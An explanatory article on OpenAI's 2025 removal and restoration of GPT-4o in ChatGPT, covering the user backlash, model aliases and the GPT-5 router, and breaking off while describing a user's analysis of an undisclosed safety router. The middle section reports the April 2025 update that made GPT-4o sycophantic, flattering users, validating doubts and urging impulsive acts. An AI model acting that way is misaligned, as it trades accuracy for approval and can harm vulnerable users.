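# The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the user backlash, and accountability when a model is swapped

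## GPT-4o in ChatGPT before August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users protested, and within a week paying subscribers had GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later described this as deprecating the model and then restoring access. The episode raised a question of accountability, because people had come to rely on how one particular model behaved, while OpenAI alone decided which model the name referred to, when to change it and how much to tell anyone.

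ChatGPT has several parts, and OpenAI can change each of them without renaming anything. The central part is the model, a network whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, which are set by training. Further training changes the weights and, strictly speaking, produces a new model. OpenAI also places a system prompt before every conversation, containing written instructions that users do not normally see. It can change these instructions without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed GPT-4o's system instructions on 12 May 2025 so that the model would more reliably call the image generator when a user wanted a picture.

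Safety filters are usually separate models that screen messages and answers. OpenAI offers one, called omni-moderation-latest, to outside developers through its API, the paid interface that connects their software to the company's models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API lists a new version, released in September 2024, that covered two more categories of harm. ChatGPT's memory stores details from a user's earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, so two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers. ChatGPT could also change which model answered. From 14 May 2025, it switched free users to GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, once they had used up their allowance of GPT-4o messages.

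### Model, snapshot and alias

Unlike ChatGPT users, developers can guard against such changes by requesting a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o* developer documentation page, snapshots let a developer "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior stays consistent. GPT-4o has three, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A program that calls gpt-4o-2024-11-20 gets the November model for as long as OpenAI keeps it running.

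An alias is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. OpenAI added one called chatgpt-4o-latest to the API on 15 August 2024 and described it as a "dynamic model" that would follow the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A program that called this alias got a different model in early April 2025 than in early March, without any change to its code. The short name gpt-4o is also an alias, and it points to the August 2024 snapshot although a newer one exists.

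In the spring of 2025, the name "GPT-4o" referred to different versions of the model in ChatGPT and the API. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, gpt-4o in the API was still the version from the previous August, while ChatGPT ran a version that OpenAI had updated that week. Developers could reach the ChatGPT version through the alias, at $5 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.50 for gpt-4o. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the alias risky to build on because of "its tendency to change without warning". He also complained that OpenAI had not put the March update in the changelog, where developers would look for it. The changelog has no entry for any of the GPT-4o updates that ChatGPT received between January and May 2025.

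OpenAI did not present the alias as stable. It recommended other models for most software and offered this one for testing its latest improvements to chat. Still, the documentation was poor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page repeats the sentence about locking in a version, but the only version listed under it is chatgpt-4o-latest. The page also gives a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, although OpenAI had announced in January 2025 that GPT-4o's training data in ChatGPT ran to June 2024. OpenAI has since become more open, at least about the timing of changes. In 2026 it logged changes to a newer alias, chat-latest, in the changelog, and it was still re-pointing that alias in October.

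On 27 March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it planned to bring the latest improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks", but it did not release that model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the protest, found that gpt-4o-2024-11-20 was still the most recent fixed snapshot more than a year later, by which time OpenAI had also shut down the alias. Anyone who now tests GPT-4o through the API is therefore testing a model at least two announced updates behind the one ChatGPT users lost.

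### Fifteen months as the default

OpenAI released GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) presented a single model that could take in text, audio, images and video and reply to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. On English text and code, it matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous flagship. For most people, the larger change was the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* opened the company's best model to people who paid nothing, with a cap on messages that would vary with demand, and promised them memory and file uploads too.

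By Wu's count from OpenAI's release records, GPT-4o then remained the default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. That made it the longest-serving default apart from the original ChatGPT model. OpenAI reported more than 100 million weekly users at GPT-4o's launch and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* at the end of April 2025, 500 million. Most of those people had probably never used ChatGPT with any other default.

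Many users perceived a persona in GPT-4o, with a tone and manner they would recognize from one day to the next. OpenAI built much of this on purpose and used the phrase "default personality". Memory let ChatGPT pick up where an earlier conversation had stopped. Advanced Voice, which reached paying users in September 2024, ran on GPT-4o's native audio. OpenAI advertised that the feature could detect non-verbal cues, such as how fast a user spoke, and "respond with emotion". In June 2025 the company made the voice's pauses and emphasis more lifelike and improved how it expressed empathy and sarcasm. GPT-4o's written style also had distinctive features, including emoji.

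These features come from different parts of ChatGPT. Tone comes largely from the model's weights and the system prompt, while memory is part of the product and differs for every user. A person attached to "4o" was responding to a combination of these parts, and a snapshot in the API would have preserved only the weights.

### The updates

OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while it was the default. The release notes for ChatGPT give this sequence:

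| Date | What changed, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Release |
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users "tend to prefer", with no description of the difference |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files; memory updates with key parts of a conversation |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing and more thorough work with files, for paid tiers |
| 29 January 2025 | Training data to June 2024 instead of November 2023; gains on images, mathematics and science; more emoji |
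| 27 March 2025 | Closer adherence to instructions, cleaner code, a better grasp of implied intent; fewer emoji |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to when it saves memories; stronger problem-solving; more "proactive" replies |
| 29 April 2025 | Return to an earlier version |
| 12 May 2025 | New system instructions for image generation |

These were mostly new models in the strict sense. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that each main update involves new post-training, the stage that turns a network already trained on a mass of data into an assistant. It counted five major updates to personality and helpfulness by 2 May 2025 but did not name them. The release notes list six updates before the rollback, so the number of models that had been called "GPT-4o" depends on the source and on what counts as major.

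GPT-4o's persona also changed between winter and spring. In January OpenAI announced that the model had become more enthusiastic with emoji, and in March it said early testers were seeing fewer of them.

In the August 2024 note, the oddest of the set, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the new responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. It released the update anyway because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer it. Eight months later, OpenAI made a serious mistake by relying on the same kind of evidence.

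### The April 2025 update and its rollback

The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The cause was in the last stage of training, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals. These signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behavior.

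For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user, in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. This single complaint does not show how common such answers were. The same post also said "There's no accountability," an objection that would return in August. The writer wanted to know how the model differed from one day to the next, and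 did not think a post on Twitter was enough.

Before the launch, some of the expert testers who spend time with each OpenAI model reported that the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off. Its automated evaluations looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried it. None of the evaluations that decided a launch measured sycophancy, though people inside the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive response from users, a decision it called wrong a week later.

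OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had seen the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days and showed that OpenAI had kept the old model in working order and could quickly bring it back for everyone when it wanted to.

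OpenAI then promised to treat personality and other behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its review. In some cases volunteers would try new versions first, and users would be able to choose among several default personalities. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The most important promise for later events was that it would now announce changes to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain their known limitations. It acknowledged that this mattered because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

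OpenAI did not keep its promise of notice for long. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier. The release notes record the withdrawal but not the deployment.

The notes list no further update to GPT-4o between 12 May and the arrival of GPT-5. If they are complete, the model that users lost and defended in August was the one OpenAI had restored at the end of April. This was most likely the 27 March version, which would have been a little over four months old by August.

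## August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and GPT-4o returns for subscribers

On Thursday 7 August 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT accounts to GPT-5, and each account lost its older models when it received the new one. That day's release notes listed eight models for retirement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, and the reasoning models o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was "no deprecation period at all". OpenAI has since removed the list from the 7 August entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, but the original wording survives on devicebase (2025), a site that collects notices of software updates.

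The change also affected past conversations. When users reopened old chats, those with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5, and those with o3 continued with GPT-5 Thinking. But spoken conversations still ran on GPT-4o, according to the original notes. In the same notes, OpenAI gave users of Standard Voice Mode, an older speech feature, 30 days' notice that it planned to withdraw the feature.

Businesses got better terms than individuals when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, according to a page for workplace customers on OpenAI's training site, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

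| Customer | Position after the launch |
|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5 up to a usage limit, then GPT-5 mini; no GPT-4o and no model picker |
| Plus and Pro | No older models; a choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5 Pro for Pro subscribers |
| Team | GPT-5 as the default; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini for another 60 days |
| Enterprise | GPT-5 a week later; administrators could switch the older models back on |
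| API | All the older models, as before |

Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, also kept their existing models for 60 days. OpenAI last updated the workplace page on 8 August, so it may have set some of these terms after the first complaints. A small company on the Team plan had two months to test GPT-5 against its old model, while a Pro subscriber paying $200 a month had no such period.

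API customers kept all their models. OpenAI publishes a deprecation policy for them, and their software would break if a model disappeared overnight. In April, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders had written in a comment quoted by Willison that the company wanted developers to have a stable experience and did not want to "force them to swap models every few months". He added that some prompts always work less well on a new model, especially when people have tuned them to the quirks of the old one. Many ChatGPT subscribers faced the same problem, having spent months learning how to get what they wanted from GPT-4o or o3.

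### Why OpenAI wanted a single system

OpenAI's main reason for removing GPT-4o was that people should not have to choose a model. Before the launch, the model picker showed subscribers both "4o", a general chat model, and "o4-mini", a small reasoning model, and the names did not explain the difference. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written "We hate the model picker as much as you do" and promised a return to "magic unified intelligence", in a post that Willison reproduced. Before the August launch, he told reporters that the picker was a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also gave simplicity as the reason for removing GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

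Few critics defended the old model menu. Willison called the choice among GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini "notoriously bad" design and thought it had kept many people on GPT-4o, so they missed a year of progress in other models.

Altman soon published figures that supported this. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on any given day. Within days of the launch, the shares were 24% and 7%, as Willison reported on 10 August. The earlier Plus figure is especially low given that the $20-a-month plan included reasoning models. Altman did not say how much of the rise came from automatic switching and how much from people choosing GPT-5 Thinking. The figures also measure only use, and many of the extra reasoning answers may have been no better than quick ones.

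### How the router worked

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models with a router in front of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, lists each model's internal name and the older model it succeeded.

| Model | Successor to | Use in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Quick answers to most questions |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Reasoning on harder problems |
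| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Quick answers after a user reaches the limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Reasoning after a user reaches the limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | A setting of gpt-5-thinking that uses more computing power in parallel |

ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Launch of GPT-5 Model Across All Tiers* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a system of reasoning, non-reasoning, and router models". In the API, "GPT-5" was the reasoning model alone, and developers could also call its mini version or the even smaller nano. A researcher who tested GPT-5 through the API that week was therefore not testing what most ChatGPT users had.

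When a user sent a message, the router chose between the quick model and the reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the answer would need tools such as web search, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this." If the user had already reached the usage limit, a mini model answered instead.

Suppose a user asks how many grams of flour there are in a cup. The question is short, needs no tools and contains no request for careful thought, so the router should send it to gpt-5-main, which answers at once. If the user had added "think hard about this", the router might have sent it to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The same user then asks for a four-week rota for nine nurses in which nobody works more than three nights in a row and everyone gets two free weekends. This request is more complex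 because the constraints interact, and a quick answer is likely to break one of them. The router should therefore send it to gpt-5-thinking, which works through the constraints before it replies. If the user had run out of messages, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have drawn up the rota instead.

"Should" is necessary here because OpenAI did not publish how the router weighed these factors. The newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* pointed out that the router's architecture is undisclosed.

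According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router kept learning from data on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers proved correct. For example, if many users got a quick answer to a certain kind of question and then switched to the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, the router could learn to send such questions there directly. OpenAI did not say how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave each kind of data.

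The launch post did not discuss some consequences of this design. Only paying users had a model picker, so the data on when users switched models presumably came from them, although the router also served everyone else. The router was also trained on user preferences, the kind of evidence that had misled OpenAI about GPT-4o in April. The risk was smaller for the router because the data affected only which model answered, not how any model wrote. Still, continuous training meant that the same question could go to different models from one week to the next, with no new release for OpenAI to announce.

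GPT-5 also changed what a model name meant in ChatGPT. "GPT-4o" had referred to successive versions of a model, while "GPT-5" referred to several models at once, so two people who selected it and typed the same prompt could get answers from different models. OpenAI said it planned to merge their abilities into a single model in the near future.

### The launch-day failure

The router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, broke on the first day. In an 8 August post that Willison preserved, Altman wrote that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He did not say how many hours the fault lasted or where messages went during it. His description suggests that hard questions were going to the quick model, which would have produced the nurses' rota fast and probably got it wrong.

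ChatGPT did not show users which of the models behind GPT-5 had written an answer. A shallow reply to a difficult question might have been the best GPT-5 could do, or the router might have misjudged the question. The user might have reached the limit and been talking to a mini model, or the router might not have been working at all. Users could not tell these cases apart, and people concluded that the new model was worse than the old one. Anand Chowdhary, a co-founder of the software company FirstQuadrant, told Goldman that routing "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it doesn't.

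Some users suspected OpenAI of saving money at their expense. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described a sense among professional users that the invisible router was now sending all their questions to cheaper, weaker models. The fault could explain some of what they saw without any cost-cutting motive. Outsiders can't confirm this, because only OpenAI had the records of which model had answered each question.

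On 8 August, Altman said OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the point at which the router switched to reasoning, so that users would get the right model more often. He said OpenAI would also make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query". The router change meant that GPT-5 behaved differently on Friday than on Thursday, which made early reviews hard to interpret. No label showing which model answered appears in the release notes for the rest of August.

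Fixing the router did not help people who missed GPT-4o's tone, because OpenAI had changed the tone on purpose. Its launch post described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emoji and subtler follow-up questions. Users who wanted a different tone could choose one of four preset personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Listener, which OpenAI described as warm and laid-back, was probably the closest to what many protesters wanted, but it still ran on GPT-5.

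### The protest and the first concession

Complaints filled r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, within hours of the launch. By 8 August, users were complaining about GPT-5's lack of personality, its short replies, its worse performance on some tasks and usage limits that they reached too soon, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI could fix the limits and some of the poor answers within GPT-5, but only the old model could fully satisfy users who missed its personality.

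The day after the launch, Altman and several OpenAI researchers and engineers answered questions on Reddit, where GPT-4o was the main topic. One user wrote "BRING BACK 4o GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that this was an "evocative image" and that OpenAI was "working on something now". Another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 as well, arguing that the older models had distinct personalities and creative rhythms. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* noted that most requests were calmer. One user asked why OpenAI was removing the variants "when we all have unique communication styles".

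Other posts were more specific about how people had used GPT-4o. Willison quoted a commenter who accepted that GPT-5 was meant to be stronger at reasoning and code but relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations. The commenter wrote that the change affected their ability to work. Platformer quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes that accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". Its writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

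On OpenAI's own forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* claimed that the company had assured the poster in writing in June 2025 that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5 and that newer models would be added as options. The claim rests on the poster's word. If it is true, OpenAI removed the model two months after someone there had assured a customer it would stay.

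Journalists and bloggers chose these quotations for their force, from people upset enough to post, so the quotations can't show how common such feelings were among 700 million users. Researchers later counted and classified much larger sets of posts. The quotations do show that attachment and practical reliance often occurred in the same person, which made it hard to separate protesters who missed a tool from those who missed a companion.

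Shortly before noon in California on Friday 8 August, about a day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said GPT-4o would return for Plus users, and OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to support it. He repeated the offer on X the same day and said that Plus subscribers would get double the usage limits for GPT-5. Both posts are from Friday, although Platformer's column dates the concession to Sunday.

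When OpenAI first brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, it was still "trying to gather more data on the tradeoffs" before deciding how long to keep the older models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* (2025). Support depended on usage, which put GPT-4o at a disadvantage because subscribers had to find and turn on a setting for legacy models before OpenAI could count their use.

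### Altman on attachment

A few days later, Altman wrote in a post that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He admitted, in parentheses, that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes the passage.

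The apology was narrow. The sentence mentions attachment first, but the mistake Altman admitted concerns workflows, which is the complaint a business customer would make. He did not say that it had been wrong to take the model away from people who confided in it. He seems to have had mixed feelings about those users. TechRadar's headline, *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*, indicates that some of that use worried him.

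Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking attachment closely "for the past year or so". Turley, who ran the product, told The Verge on 12 August that the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Both statements can be true, because OpenAI could have known that users were attached and still underestimated how strongly. But it must have had some idea, given what it had written in May about users who sought personal advice. Three months after promising to announce even subtle changes, it removed the default model without warning users.

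### The terms of 12 August

On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI turned the tentative offer into a settled arrangement. GPT-4o went back into the model picker by default for everyone on a paid plan. These plans, with the prices that VentureBeat gave, were Plus at $20 a month, Team at $30, Pro at $200, and the Enterprise and Edu plans for large organizations and universities. A new setting, "Show additional models", brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, along with GPT-5 Thinking mini. GPT-4.5 returned for Pro subscribers only, because it needed too many GPUs, the processors that run the models. (Some accounts date Altman's announcement to 13 August, probably because of time zones.)

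OpenAI also let users choose between three modes of GPT-5: Fast for the quick model, Thinking for the reasoning model, and Auto, which left the decision to the router. Altman expected most people to want Auto. Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week before being switched to the mini version. OpenAI warned that it might change these limits again depending on usage.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back in text chats, because the setting for additional models was only for paying customers. In *If we use AI to make decisions for us*, dbreunig (2025) roughly estimated that about 5% of ChatGPT's 700 million users paid, with a likely range of 3% to 8%. On that estimate, some 35 million people regained GPT-4o and about 665 million did not. Not all free users can have wanted it back, and many may not have noticed the change, but those who had come to depend on GPT-4o could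 get it back in ChatGPT only by paying $20 a month.

GPT-4o was still available through the API, and Willison thought that a small, determined group might move to other companies' chat services that used it. The experience would not have been quite the same, since the API's gpt-4o was an older version and came without ChatGPT's memory.

The most important term for later events was Altman's promise to give notice before deprecating GPT-4o. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," he wrote on X, without saying how many days that meant or how OpenAI would deliver the notice. OpenAI's official record does not contain the promise. The release notes entry for 12 August has nearly the same sentences as his post, in the same order, but omits the one about notice.

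Turley went further in an interview with Heath that day, saying that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss". The Verge reported that OpenAI would no longer remove old models in general without warning, and Heath quoted Turley giving a reason that would apply to any of them: "we have to give people some level of predictability when there's a major change". That week, API customers could look up a written policy with dates for individual models, while ChatGPT subscribers had only a post on X and remarks in an interview.

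OpenAI's actions over the following months were consistent with the new approach. In September, it kept Standard Voice Mode beyond the planned end date because the feature was "special to some folks". When it replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November, it kept the GPT-5 models in a legacy menu for three months so that users could compare the two, and it stated that period in the release notes at the time of the change.

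### A warmer GPT-5

While restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI was also making GPT-5 more like it. Altman announced an update that would make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. He had just brought GPT-4o back by popular demand, but the remark fits his view that users' tastes differed. He named personal customization as the long-term answer.

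OpenAI released the update on 15 August. It said in the release notes that users had found the first version of GPT-5 "too reserved and professional". The new version would add small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognize a user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests compared with the earlier personality.

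In practice the two are hard to tell apart. "Good question" is courteous only when the question is good, so a model that says it routinely will also flatter users. OpenAI admitted that teaching a model to be warm without being sycophantic was an open research problem. It did not publish the test results with the announcement, so outsiders had to take the claim on trust.

OpenAI handled this change better than the one in April. It told users about the update even though it expected the difference to be subtle, and it gave the reason and some examples. But it had changed GPT-5's default personality eight days after release without changing the model's name, and users who had liked the reserved version could not keep it.

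### The arguments about automatic choice

OpenAI had reasons besides simplicity for replacing GPT-4o. By its own measurements, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. In tests with prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. If these figures are right, people who stayed with GPT-4o out of habit were getting worse information and more flattery, and changing the default helped hundreds of millions of them without any effort from them. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, so some displeasure was to be expected even if the change was good for them.

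Some people outside OpenAI defended routing on practical grounds. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab has studied it, told Goldman that a router lets a company keep using older models for the questions they still answer well, so the money spent training them isn't wasted. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the software company Anyscale, pointed out that an engineer can replace one part of such a system without rebuilding the whole.

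Both arguments are sound from the provider's side, but the protesters gained little from them. OpenAI launched its router and removed the older models on the same day, so the benefit that You described went unused in ChatGPT. The ease of replacement that Nishihara valued also lets a provider change a product without changing its name.

Critics mainly objected that automatic model selection made ChatGPT less predictable. Willison had the impression that experienced users did not welcome the router, because the choice of model can dramatically change the answer. Although the router was meant to spare people that choice, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, was already advising them to select GPT-5 Thinking by hand if they could, or to add words like "think harder" to their prompts. Users on the free plan could only change their prompts. You, for his part, believed that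 the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and that small contradictions slipped in when it combined the results, though he could not confirm this.

Critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. Platformer argued that users had no reason to let a company choose for them, since platforms will push people toward the cheapest option whenever they can. OpenAI did not list cost among the router's factors, and nobody outside the company showed that the router favored cheap models. But the switch to a mini model at the usage limit is clearly meant to save resources, and OpenAI published no figures on how often each model answered. The suspicion was reasonable, and OpenAI could have addressed it by showing the model's name beside each reply.

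Much of this dispute was about the default model, and OpenAI had a strong case on that point. Most people never opened the model picker, and a system that recognizes a hard question will serve them better than a fixed model that doesn't. Removing GPT-4o needed a separate justification, because OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default and left the old models in a settings menu. It did that for paying users five days later, with no apparent harm to the simplicity it wanted. Cost is the obvious remaining reason, since every extra model occupies GPUs, but Altman gave that reason only for GPT-4.5. The router also proved less essential than OpenAI had suggested. In December, the company stopped automatically switching free users to reasoning.

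Platformer's column proposed rules for the industry. Companies should give people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm, and where they can't offer control they should show users which model is answering. The AI company Anthropic had already done part of this. It announced the end of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut off access two months later, and about 200 people still held a mock funeral for one of them in San Francisco on 2 August. Notice, then, does not prevent grief, but it gives people time to prepare. (The column's author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

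Some critics thought OpenAI was wrong to bring GPT-4o back. Futurism's *To the Curb* described its return as a company giving in to users who were hooked on flattery, even though sycophantic chatbots had contributed to delusions and breaks from reality in some of them. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI itself had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If that was a reason to withdraw the model, it also applied to subscribers, yet the August terms kept GPT-4o available to the people who wanted it most.

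Casey Fiesler, a professor, considered the problem ethically complicated. In a TikTok video that Willison summarized, she argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that losing the model without warning could be unpleasant for someone who already relies on it for such advice. Her point holds whether or not GPT-4o was good for the people who relied on it. More dependent users needed a more gradual withdrawal, but OpenAI had given its 60 days to the Team plan.

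## September to December 2025: messages sent to another model without notice

Subscribers who regained GPT-4o in August could still select it in the autumn, but by late September selecting it no longer guaranteed that it would answer. OpenAI first mentioned this change on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which is mostly about parental controls and the company's work with doctors. In one paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its example was a conversation in which its system detected "signs of acute distress".

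OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models spend more time on the context and are trained to reason about written safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In the company's tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick with prompts written to get around them. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the plan affected everyone who had gone back to it.

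In August the router chose between the quick model and the reasoning model behind GPT-5. OpenAI now also planned to use it on messages that people had addressed to a different model by name. The post did not give a start date, offer a way to opt out or describe what users would see when a switch happened.

### What users found, and what Turley confirmed

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described a wave of Reddit threads in late September in which paying users complained that ChatGPT was moving them off their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) dates the discovery of the cause to 27 September, when a user on X published technical data from ChatGPT that listed the answering model as gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented.

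Users also found a second unfamiliar model name, gpt-5-a-t-mini. The model seemed to answer possible requests for something illegal, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

Turley responded on X in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He acknowledged "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if users asked.

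Suppose a subscriber selects GPT-4o and asks for help with a cover letter, then mentions having cried all morning about losing their last job, then returns to the letter. Under Turley's description, GPT-4o would write the first and third replies, and a GPT-5 model might write the second. All three would appear in the same conversation, and the subscriber could easily mistake the second for an unusual reply from GPT-4o.

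Asking ChatGPT "Which model are you?" would not necessarily tell a puzzled user which model had written an earlier reply. The question is a separate message with no emotional content, so GPT-4o might answer it and truthfully give its own name. Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model did not cover earlier replies.

### "Acute distress" and "sensitive and emotional topics"

OpenAI described safety routing three times in about a month, and the descriptions differ.

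| | 2 September post | Turley, 28 September | Release notes, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | "Sensitive parts of conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress |
| Model that takes over | A reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for such topics | GPT-5 Instant, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model |
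| Duration | Not given | One message at a time | Not given |
| Disclosure | Not given | When the user asks | When the user asks |

OpenAI's first wording gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, so strictly read, it did not limit the switching to such cases. But it was the only example OpenAI gave, and most readers would have expected other cases to be similarly serious. Critics treated the wording as a narrow promise that OpenAI then broke. *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, from heise, said it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be before the model changed.

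The two phrases also describe different things. Acute distress is a person's state, so a clinician could read a set of rerouted messages and judge how often the system had been right. "Sensitive and emotional topics" refers to subject matter, which includes both a cheerful message about a new baby and a calm one about a grandmother's funeral twenty years ago. Switching models for either message is a mistake if OpenAI routes only for acute distress, but correct if it routes for emotional topics. Under the broader standard, hardly anything a user could show the company would count as an error.

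OpenAI made few commitments in either statement that an outsider could check. Turley wrote that the system "may" switch models, and he described the switching as a test. OpenAI's only firm commitment was that users would be told which model was responding if they asked, which it repeated on 3 October.

### The analysis of 28 September

Lex, a pseudonymous user, tried to establish what triggered the router, using a log of 48 exchanges between one user and ChatGPT, with GPT-5 in automatic mode. Lex published the raw data. The user in the log had given the model a persona called Nexus and often addressed it by that name.

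ChatGPT's replies came with technical data that users do not normally see. Lex isolated the exchanges in which three fields showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled, that it had taken precedence for that message, and that gpt-5-chat-safety had answered. Lex also classified the user's prompts in these exchanges by intent, and used DeepSeek V3.1, an AI model running locally, for the parsing and analysis.

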